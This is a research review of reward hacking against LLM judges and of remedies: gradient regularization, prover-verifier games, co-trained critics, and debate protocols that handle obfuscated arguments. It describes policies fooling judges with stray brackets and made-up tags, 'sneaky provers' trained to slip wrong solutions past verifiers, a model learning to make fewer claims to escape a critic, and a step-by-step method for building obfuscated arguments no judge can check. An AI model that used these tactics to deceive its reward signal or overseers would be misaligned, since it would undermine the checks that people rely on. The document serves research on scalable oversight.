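The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it still collapsed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only training against the distilled one produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Agreement on ordinary responses is evidently a poor predictor of what happens once a policy starts producing unusual ones.

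Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that longer reasoning helps, which is a fair reading if the aim is to match the gold judge. But the best policies got their scores by fooling the gold judge, so the table shows which judges stayed closest to it on strange outputs, including those it judged wrongly. This gives the hopeful view some support, because a small judge can apparently match its teacher's verdicts on outputs far from its training examples. With a teacher that was harder to fool, the same training method might have worked as intended.

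### Static accuracy and worth as a reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that static accuracy was a poor guide, but in this study the reasoning judges did worse. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it gave its verdict without reasoning. They trained smaller judges to match it, some of which reasoned before answering while others answered immediately.

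The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the judges that answered immediately trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which means winning about two matches in three. A version of one reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final and most accurate version, with 82.3%.

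The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and reasoning judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In both studies, the winning judges worked the same way as the gold judge, which reasoned at length in one study and answered immediately in the other. They may have won simply because they shared more of the gold judge's tendencies. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and their follow-up did little to rule it out. A different, much larger Qwen3 judge preferred stories from the models trained against immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of those models' stories began with the same line.

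So to find out whether a judge will make a good reward, a developer has to train a policy against it and check the result with a method that doesn't share the judge's errors, which for stories probably means human readers. Policies trained against larger judges were generally rated higher here, but those ratings come from the same gold judge.

### Penalizing steep rewards

The other half of the hopeful view concerns the optimizer. A KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point, which also limits how much it can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose letting the policy move as far as it likes while steering it away from places where the reward is steep. Training then maximizes

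J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ is the policy's weights and J(φ) is the average reward it earns from the judge. The gradient ∇J(φ) gives the direction and steepness of the change in that reward as the weights change, and the penalty is its squared length. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a narrow peak, a tiny change in the weights alters the reward a great deal, so the penalty is large. On a broad plateau it is small.

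The reason to prefer plateaus is that a narrow peak often indicates a mistake by the judge. Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 out of 5, then gives it 5 once somebody adds a few stray brackets. The answer's real quality has hardly changed, so at least one of the scores must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound:

excess error ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

Excess error measures how much worse the judge's scores predict preferences than the true reward would. P is the chance that two answers sampled from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other yet get scores more than K apart. L is the maximum rate at which true quality can change with distance, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The bound applies when K is larger than Lδ, so that the scores differ by more than true quality could. Under further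 assumptions, a flatter maximum provably gives a smaller upper bound on P.

The proof shows that a judge with many sharp jumps must be inaccurate, but not that a judge without them is accurate. It also treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. Mathematics fits this assumption especially badly, since the wrong total of 31 in Wang's example is one digit away from the correct 41. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

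The method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the steepness. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

### The test on school mathematics

In the experiment closest to this report's subject, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge received both the policy's answer and the correct one, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. They repeated the training with an exact check of the answer instead of the judge. Both versions included a small reward for correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

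| Restraint on training | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The larger policy's accuracy started at 37.5%, so training against the judge with no restraint almost destroyed its ability. The policies had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up tags. The gradient grew when the hacking began, as the theory predicts. With gradient regularization, training against the same judge raised the larger policy's accuracy to 67.8%. Accuracy was measured against answer keys, so the objection to gold judges does not apply.

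The comparison with the KL penalty is less secure. Ackermann and colleagues reused conservative strengths for both methods from other experiments rather than tuning them for this task, so a better-chosen KL penalty might narrow the gap. The results for the larger policy come from single runs. Even the best policy trained with the judge remained 8 to 15 points below its counterpart trained with the exact check.

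The type of hacking matters too. If a judge has the correct answer and is still fooled by stray brackets, its mistake is erratic, which is the kind the method should catch. But many slightly different versions of a fluent solution with one wrong sum would probably fool a judge without an answer key, so the reward around that solution could be quite flat and the method might miss it.

Ackermann and colleagues themselves warn that if a judge has flat regions where it is wrong, gradient regularization could steer the policy into them and cause reward hacking, and a developer watching the gradient for signs of trouble would be misled. They saw no such case. But the formula in Liu and colleagues' experiments is a plausible candidate for such a region, because it worked across many requests, several versions of the judge's instructions and two judges, although that isn't the same as flatness in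 the policy's weights.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularization independently in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, with mixed results. They planted a loophole in the prompts of mathematics problems and used no judge model. After one pass through the training data, true reward was 0.39 with regularization and 0.19 without it. After two passes, it was zero in both cases. A loophole that always works may be the kind of flat, wrong maximum that the warning describes.

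Deng and colleagues' method kept the true reward above 0.5 throughout. It starts with brief supervised training on clean data, records the main directions in which the weights move, and then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. The result is preliminary, from a workshop paper, and the method needs some trustworthy examples to start from.

### What would refute this view

The hopeful view explains well why the same judge can ruin one run and help another. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended at 1.9% or 67.8% with the same judge, depending on how its developers restrained training. That difference is hard to explain on a purely pessimistic account, in which a fixed judge's errors determine the outcome. The hopeful view also explains the large gap between Plesner and colleagues' two verifiers.

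Liu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this case. Improving the non-reasoning judges only delayed the collapse, and improving the reasoning judges led to policies that fooled the gold judge as well. Defenders of the case can reply that the gold judge was itself a weak critic and that those runs did not use gradient regularization.

A decisive test would use tasks that are hard to judge but have an answer key, judges of varying accuracy without access to the key, and long training runs with a well-tuned restraint on optimization. If the hopeful view is right, policies trained against better judges should reach higher true accuracy and stay there. That view would be wrong if better judges only delayed the fall in accuracy and every policy ended up about equally bad.

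## The case for retraining the critic alongside the generator

In most of the experiments so far, the judge stayed fixed while the generator changed, so the generator could move toward the mistakes the judge was worst at spotting. On a third view, the remedy is to retrain the judge on those new mistakes, correctly labelled. None of the larger non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments trained on the generator's new outputs, which would explain why they only delayed the collapse.

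Retraining a critic on the generator's new outputs requires a source of correction other than the critic itself, such as an answer key, a program's test results, a human expert or another model. If the critic accepts a fluent mistake and then trains on its own verdict, the training reinforces the error. Methods for retraining critics differ mainly in where the correction comes from, which also limits the tasks each method can handle.

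### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game between two small neural networks. The prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The weaker verifier reads the prover's message and earns reward for answering correctly. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the answer is yes and tries to mislead it when the answer is no.

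The outcome depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would learn to use anything informative against it. If the verifier commits first, before either player knows the question, then in every equilibrium no message can make it say yes when the correct answer is no, and some message can convince it whenever the correct answer is yes. If both commit at the same time, this kind of verifier is still an equilibrium, but so is one that ignores the prover.

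In a test by Anil and colleagues, a verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover learned to send it coordinates. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover, and later the messages themselves, to get a yes verdict. At least 99% of the verifier's yes verdicts were still right. When a verifier had trained with a prover that always helped, all its yes verdicts under the same attack were wrong. So a fixed critic can withstand heavy optimization if it has trained against an opponent, at least when it has a nearly perfect way to check the answer, as this verifier did by looking where the prover pointed. Essays and long arguments rarely allow such a reliable check.

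In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models solving grade-school math problems. They trained one large prover from the GPT-4 family to play two roles, depending on its prompt. Both roles earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

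Each round began by resetting the verifier to its original weights and training it to score right solutions above wrong ones. The training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, drawn from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds and labeled using the answer key. The verifier then stayed fixed while the prover trained against it. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, an exploit that succeeded in one round no longer worked on the next verifier, so the sneaky prover needed a new exploit.

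As the rounds of retraining went on, the sneaky prover took longer to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separate sneaky provers, using three different rewards. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. The flaws also became subtler, from several obvious mistakes in early sneaky solutions to later ones that might contain a single sentence wrongly translated into an equation.

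In another variant, closer to ordinary training against a critic, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. It trained until its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then trained on the results, and a new round began. In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse, and with some medium-sized verifiers it eventually went the full 8,000 steps without collapsing.

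### Legibility and its cost

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted solutions that people could check. They gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. A prover trained only for correct answers solved many more problems than the starting model, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover also solved more problems than the starting model, and the contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss known as the "legibility tax".

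Kirchner and colleagues suggested that using two models might avoid this tax. Kim and Lee (2026) take up the idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then train a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check.

The prover-verifier game needs an answer key for every training problem, and a developer who has one could simply reward correct answers. The reasons to use the game anyway are that it produces legible solutions and that the verifier may stay reliable on problems without a key. Kirchner and colleagues used a single dataset of school mathematics, so they did not test whether it does. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover similar to the verifier can predict its mistakes more easily, but poorly tuned settings might also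 explain the result.

### A small game with k flaws

A toy game helps show why the critic should train on old outputs as well as new ones. Suppose there are k kinds of flaw, each piece of bad work contains one of them, and the critic has time to check for only one. The generator earns 1 if its work passes and 0 otherwise.

If the critic always checks for flaw 1, the generator does best by switching to flaw 2, which passes every time. A critic retrained only on the latest outputs then checks for flaw 2, and the generator moves on again. With two kinds of flaw, the moves repeat forever:

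critic checks 1 → generator uses 2 → critic checks 2 → generator uses 1 → critic checks 1

The critic catches every flawed output just after each retraining, but none once the generator has adapted. A developer who tested the critic only immediately after retraining would wrongly conclude that it misses nothing.

The critic can escape the cycle by being unpredictable. Let q_i be the probability that it checks for flaw i, so that work with flaw i passes with probability 1 − q_i. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/k. By choosing the flaw that the critic checks least often, the generator can always pass with probability 1 − 1/k or more. The critic can hold it to exactly that by checking every flaw equally often. At equilibrium, therefore,

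chance that flawed work passes = 1 − 1/k

If there are ten kinds of flaw and the critic can check for only one at a time, 90% of bad work gets through. If it can check for m of k kinds at once, the share falls to 1 − m/k. A critic that still detects old flaws as it learns new ones has a larger m, which is a reason to retrain it on every earlier round.

Now let the generator do honest work instead, which always passes but costs c, perhaps through a penalty on longer answers. Honest work earns 1 − c and flawed work earns 1 − 1/k on average, so honesty pays only if

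c < 1/k

With ten kinds of flaw, the effort of honest work, c, has to be less than a tenth of the reward. A harsher penalty for getting caught would raise this limit. If rejected work loses L instead of earning nothing, the condition becomes c < (1 + L)/k, where k is the number of kinds of flaw and the reward is 1.

Even when honest work earns the generator more reward than flawed work, the generator may not stay honest. Once all the work is honest, the critic finds no flaws, and its training no longer rewards it for checking for every flaw. If the probability that it checks for some flaw drops below c, the generator can again gain reward by including that flaw. Adding flawed work to the critic's training, either from a sneaky prover or from a store of old examples, keeps rewarding the critic for checking.

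### One accusation and an outside check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game, except that its critic reads the work before deciding what to check. In one task, the generator wrote short biographies. For each biography, the critic named a claim that it expected to be false, and an automatic validator checked that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earned 1 and the generator 0 if the claim was false, and the reverse if it was true. Both models then trained on the results with DPO, the preference method that Zhou used.

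A biography is fully correct only if its most doubtful claim is correct. If the critic could always find that claim, one check would reveal as much as checking every claim. With a critic choosing which claim to check, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, using about 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 calls. However, the same automatic checker produced both the rewards and the final scores, so a false claim that fooled it would have counted as correct in both.

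The validator's rulings were essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% at the start to 60.7%.

With a frozen critic, the same model reached 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% it reached with a retrained critic. But its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while those from the model trained with a retrained critic contained 21.6. The generator trained against the frozen critic had learned to make fewer claims, which left fewer for the critic to flag as false. Neither version rewards the generator for including more facts, so the training rules don't guarantee that retraining the critic will prevent this.

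For programming tasks, the critic proposed a test it expected the program to fail. At first, 42.3% of the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors, but after three rounds only 33.9% did. The retrained critic stayed above 39%. Most of the frozen critic's decline probably came from the generator learning to avoid its tests. Better programs would also leave fewer errors to find, but the programs trained against the frozen critic had barely improved.

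### Letting test results decide how much the critic counts

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, use test results both to correct the critic and to decide how far the generator should follow it. The generator writes eight programs for each problem, and a sandbox runs them against hidden tests. The critic predicts which programs will pass and names the type of error in those that fail. It learns from the sandbox's results. The generator's usual GRPO advantage then gets a second term:

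adjusted advantage = A + α ρ S

A is the advantage calculated from the test results, and S is the critic's score for the program, standardized within the group of eight. The constant α was 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for those eight programs. S is weighted by αρ, so a ρ of 0.7 gives it a weight of 0.35. If the scores are unrelated to the results, the weight is zero. If the critic ranks the programs backwards, the weight is negative, and the programs it scored higher are penalized.

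With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six coding benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when it trained on test results alone. When Cao and He fixed ρ at 1, which gave the critic full weight however poorly it performed, the average was 46.0%. During joint training, the correlation between critic and tests rose from 0.18 to 0.71. Some of the gain came from repeated attempts at test time rather than from training, since 1.4 points of it disappeared when the model was limited to one round of attempts instead of three.

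The critic cannot guide the generator when all eight programs fail, because there is then no correlation for the formula to use. These are the problems where the generator has the least guidance. Cao and He saw no reward hacking, which is unsurprising when test results determine how much weight the critic gets. Their method makes test results more informative, but it needs tests for every training problem, so it does not extend training to tasks without them.

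### Correct labels and a useless generator

Joint training can collapse even with reliable labels. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. As verifier, the model gives each program a score v between 0 and 1. The true value y is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A natural reward for each score is 1 − |v − y|, but it can lead to two kinds of collapse.

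In the "Safe Bet Collapse", the verifier gives every program a score of 0.5, which earns half the reward whatever the true score is. A confident guess would do at least as well on average but could earn nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the verifier's score is within 0.2 of the true score, so a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

The "Empty Solution Loop" involves the generator too. An empty program is obviously wrong, so a verifier that compares two empty programs can score both near 0 and receive almost the full reward. Because the same model writes and judges the programs, it may drift toward writing empty or trivially wrong ones that are easy to judge, while every label remains correct and the verifier's accuracy looks excellent.

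Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. This prevents the generator from earning verification reward by writing only empty programs, because it would then produce no eligible pairs.

With both safeguards, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first attempt, across three benchmarks, than a model trained with the same number of samples but only to write programs. Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose verifier was trained on programs collected before the training run began. This version did worse on all three benchmarks, which supports the claim that critics should be trained on the generator's current output.

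### Judges trained on current play

A toy experiment from 2026 tested judges against an agent that searched for their weaknesses. Each judge was a small image classifier that could see only 4 of an image's 36 cells. The agent saw the whole image, chose which cells to reveal, and named one of ten classes, such as a digit or a type of clothing. It was a search procedure that looked for whatever the judge would score highest, so it needed no training.

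One judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. As the search grew stronger, the agent named the right class less often, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six versions of three image datasets. Other judges kept training, with one small update after each play that used the image's true class as the correction. When such a judge could see the agent's claim, it learned to usually accept the claim but mark it down if the visible cells contradicted it. Naming the true class was then usually the agent's best move.

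Against the trained judge, the agent correctly identified 94% of handwritten digits and 75% of a harder set of clothing pictures, compared with 99% and 97% for a classifier that saw the whole image. Retraining left a large gap on the clothing pictures, where four cells were often not enough to expose a false claim. Adding an opposing agent made a frozen judge harder to exploit but made almost no difference once the judge had been trained. The frozen and trained runs also differed in how widely the agent searched and what the judge could see, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of retraining.

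These judges changed only a little each time, while the agent responded fully to every change. The judges did not follow the agent in a cycle, as the critic does in the k-flaw game. If the critic in that game also shifts only slightly toward whichever flaw the generator has just used, it ends up checking all the flaws about equally often.

One version of the judge learned to predict only whether the agent's claim was correct, not the class. With this judge, the agent's accuracy fell to about 10%, or chance level, in 10 of 13 setups, while the judge's training error kept falling. The cause may be the same as in the Empty Solution Loop, because a judge can easily be accurate when nearly every claim is wrong.

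### A critic corrected by another model

Essays and research reports have no tests or true labels. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) instead reward a critic according to what its feedback achieves. The generator writes a response, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives the request, both versions and the comment. It gives one overall score from 1 to 10, based on whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the response improved. This score, called TAIScore, is the critic's reward.

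The critic writes four comments on each response and trains with GRPO on the comments' scores. The generator then trains with DPO to prefer revisions over first drafts, using only revisions that a judge preferred without seeing the comment. The two steps alternate for three rounds, so the critic learns to advise the current generator.

The content of the comments mattered. Before any generator training, revisions that followed the trained critic's comments raised the score on the WritingBench benchmark by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revisions without comments and 0.55 for revisions that followed a comment on a different response. A critic trained for that generator also led to better results than critics trained for other models.

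But the judge that corrects the critic never changes, so the critic is itself optimized against a frozen judge and could learn to write comments that look more useful than they are. This is more concerning because the judge is gpt-oss-120b, which accepted made-up reasons for refusing harmless requests in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions. It agreed with the original judge on the best of four comments for 89.5% of prompts, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks, though both judges could share the same errors. A small human test gives better evidence. Three students compared responses to 50 writing prompts and preferred the generator trained with the retrained critic to the one trained with a fixed critic by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. Three rounds may still be too few for the critic to find the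 judge's weaknesses.

### How much the retraining itself adds

Three of these projects compared a critic that kept learning with one that was fixed while the generator trained. The fixed critics in the last two rows had also trained for the task beforehand.

| Task | Measure | Fixed critic | Retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (RLAC) | Problems solved | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| Biographies (RLAC) | Facts that are correct | 82.5% | 81.7% |
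| Six coding benchmarks (ExecuCritic) | Average solved | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| Writing (TAIScore) | WritingBench score | 75.96 | 76.72 |

The differences are small. The first row comes from HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the retrained critic leads by two problems. On WritingBench, the generator started at 72.33, and a fixed critic accounted for more than four fifths of the total gain. The table is stronger evidence for training a critic for its task than for retraining it continually.

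These runs may have been too short to show the benefit of retraining. Fixed critics often help at first and fail later, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, so a short run can end before the failure appears. The falling detection rate in RLAC also suggests this, but establishing it would take longer runs with independent checks.

### A verifier for the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to retrain a critic of mathematical proofs with few human labels. Experts scored proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score s, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − s|.

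Under this reward, a verifier given a flawed proof could earn full reward by predicting the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore also had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's new reward was its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

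The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its score predictions remained as accurate as before. The higher rating is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because it came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get higher ratings from the meta-verifier.

The verifier's score then became the reward for a proof generator, which also had to assess its own proof. For correctly formatted output, the reward was

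0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A generator that writes a worthless proof, rates it as worthless, and accurately describes its faults receives a reward of 0.24. If it rates the same proof as perfect, it receives nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier's analyses to help human experts label proofs, then automated the process. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to an expert.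 This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Human experts also graded the final system's best proofs for contest problems. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Because these grades came from people rather than the verifier, they show that training with largely automatic labels can produce correct proofs. They don't show how much retraining the verifier contributed, because the system also searched extensively, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times, and it was not compared with a system whose verifier stayed fixed after the first round.

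The labelling procedure works only if the verifier finds a flaw at least occasionally. If it spots a certain flaw in 10% of independent attempts, 64 attempts will all miss it only about once in 800 cases. If it spots the flaw in 1% of attempts, they will all miss it about half the time. If it cannot recognize the flaw at all, the procedure will label the proof correct no matter how many attempts it makes, and the next verifier will learn to accept similar proofs.

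## The case that some flaws are beyond any critic

Retraining a critic works only if something else can expose its mistakes. On a fourth view, some wrong arguments pass every such check because neither the critic nor the generator can feasibly find the flaw, even when both know that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in a 2020 post, *Debate update*.

### Debates between people

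Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems to prepare for training language models through debate, which Kenton and colleagues have since done. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test, but also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. In the structured version, each debater supported an answer with several subclaims. The debate then moved to one subclaim, which the debaters broke down further until they reached a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

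Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for example, a new rule let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate. Obfuscated arguments were the one tactic the researchers could not stop.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The method is to pick a subclaim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

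(1) A

(2) if A, then F

Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, it is the first. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false. Someone who cannot tell whether A is true cannot tell which assertion is wrong. The debater can split each assertion again with a fresh statement. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 subclaims, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

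A judge who distrusted every long argument in which each step has to hold would also distrust many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments that had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. However, they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so the debates show that the tactic worked on these debaters but not that the flaws were impossible to find.

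### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and each takes a lot of work to check. The critic can determine from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong but cannot identify the false subclaim. If the judge has time to check only one subclaim, the critic has to choose it at random, and the check finds the flaw 1% of the time.

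Suppose instead that the argument is sound, and a dishonest critic insists that it contains a flaw somewhere. The judge again sees 100 steps, a critic who cannot say which one is wrong, and a check that finds nothing. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge cannot tell the two situations apart.

Further checks help slowly. If the judge starts out thinking that the two situations are equally likely, and n randomly chosen subclaims all pass, then

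chance that the argument is sound = 100 / (200 − n)

After 10 checks this is 53%, and after 50 it is 67%. Reaching 90% takes 89 checks, by which point the critic has saved the judge very little work.

The same problem arises in training. If the generator receives a reward of 1 whenever a single check finds no flaw, the obfuscated argument receives 0.99 on average and the sound one receives 1. As in the k-flaw game with k = 100, honest work is worthwhile only if the extra effort it takes is worth less than a hundredth of the reward. A dishonest generator can also do well as the attacker. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that debaters in classic debate lose if they cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

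### A composite number that nobody can factor

Arithmetic has a clear example of knowing that a flaw exists without being able to find it. If n is an odd prime, 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but the calculation doesn't produce the factors, 7 and 13. Tests of this kind, such as the Miller–Rabin test, are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder, and no published method for ordinary computers can efficiently factor the product of two large random primes.

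*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a generator could use this to argue that such a product, x, is prime. The generator divides the possible factors into intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor of x. If 100 intervals cover the numbers up to the square root of x, exactly one claim is false, because the smaller of the two primes lies in just one interval. Both sides can run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that x is composite, but the critic cannot say which claim is false without narrowing down the factor. If the generator keeps dividing the disputed interval, the critic eventually has to find the factor.

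Barnes and Christiano used a similar example but doubted that it would defeat a real debate. The honest side could explain that the proof behind a primality test is far easier to check than a claim about factors, so not finding a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the search for a way around obfuscated arguments as active research. Two months later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate. The prover is the generator, which argues for an answer. The estimator is a critic that judges how likely each subclaim is to be true, without ever having to say where the flaw is.

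1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account which of the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim. This becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.

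After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge decides directly whether the last claim is true. In earlier forms of debate, the critic chose which subclaim to pursue, so an honest critic who could not locate the flaw had no good way to choose.

Each round gives the prover a reward, and the estimator receives the negative of it:

reward = w × a × (outcome − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The value of a is +1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. In the last round, the outcome is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws true or false for each subclaim using the estimator's probabilities, and the outcome is whether the claim would then hold. The prover therefore gains when the estimator contradicts itself or the judge, as long as the prover predicted the direction of the error. The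 weight w grows each round, so an honest prover can more than recover small early losses. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with one drawn from the estimator's first probability.

In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, calls 99% too low, and the judge rules on it with a weight of 1, the prover gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, for an average of zero. Calling 99% too high also averages zero. A prover that knew where the flaw was could gain 0.99 by choosing that subclaim and calling the estimate too high, but this would point the judge to the flaw.

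The estimator's probabilities also have to be consistent with its estimate that the conclusion is false. If it treated the subclaims as independent, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 are true. Instead, it can give the first subclaim a probability of 99/100, the second 98/99 if the first is true, and so on, down to zero for the last if the other 99 are true. Each subclaim still has a 99% chance of being true overall, but the chance that all 100 are true is zero.

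### When an honest argument loses

A dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a sound argument. It declares the conclusion false and gives each of the 100 true subclaims a probability of 99%. The honest prover can challenge any one of these estimates as too low, and the judge will agree. But the prover earns only 0.01, because each estimate is off by just one percentage point, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

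Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. If the prover says that two thirds of the papers do, at least a quarter of those would have to turn out not to support the claim before the majority changed. Here ρ is 4, regardless of the number of papers.

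The theorem has two parts. The first covers an honest prover that can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, using arguments of stability ρ or better. Over d rounds of decomposition, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computation the estimator has. The second part covers a prover that sometimes gives wrong answers. For any such prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

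(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error term that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each claim has few subclaims, although its cost grows exponentially with their number. If η is small enough, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first preprint's main theorem and revises the definition of stability.

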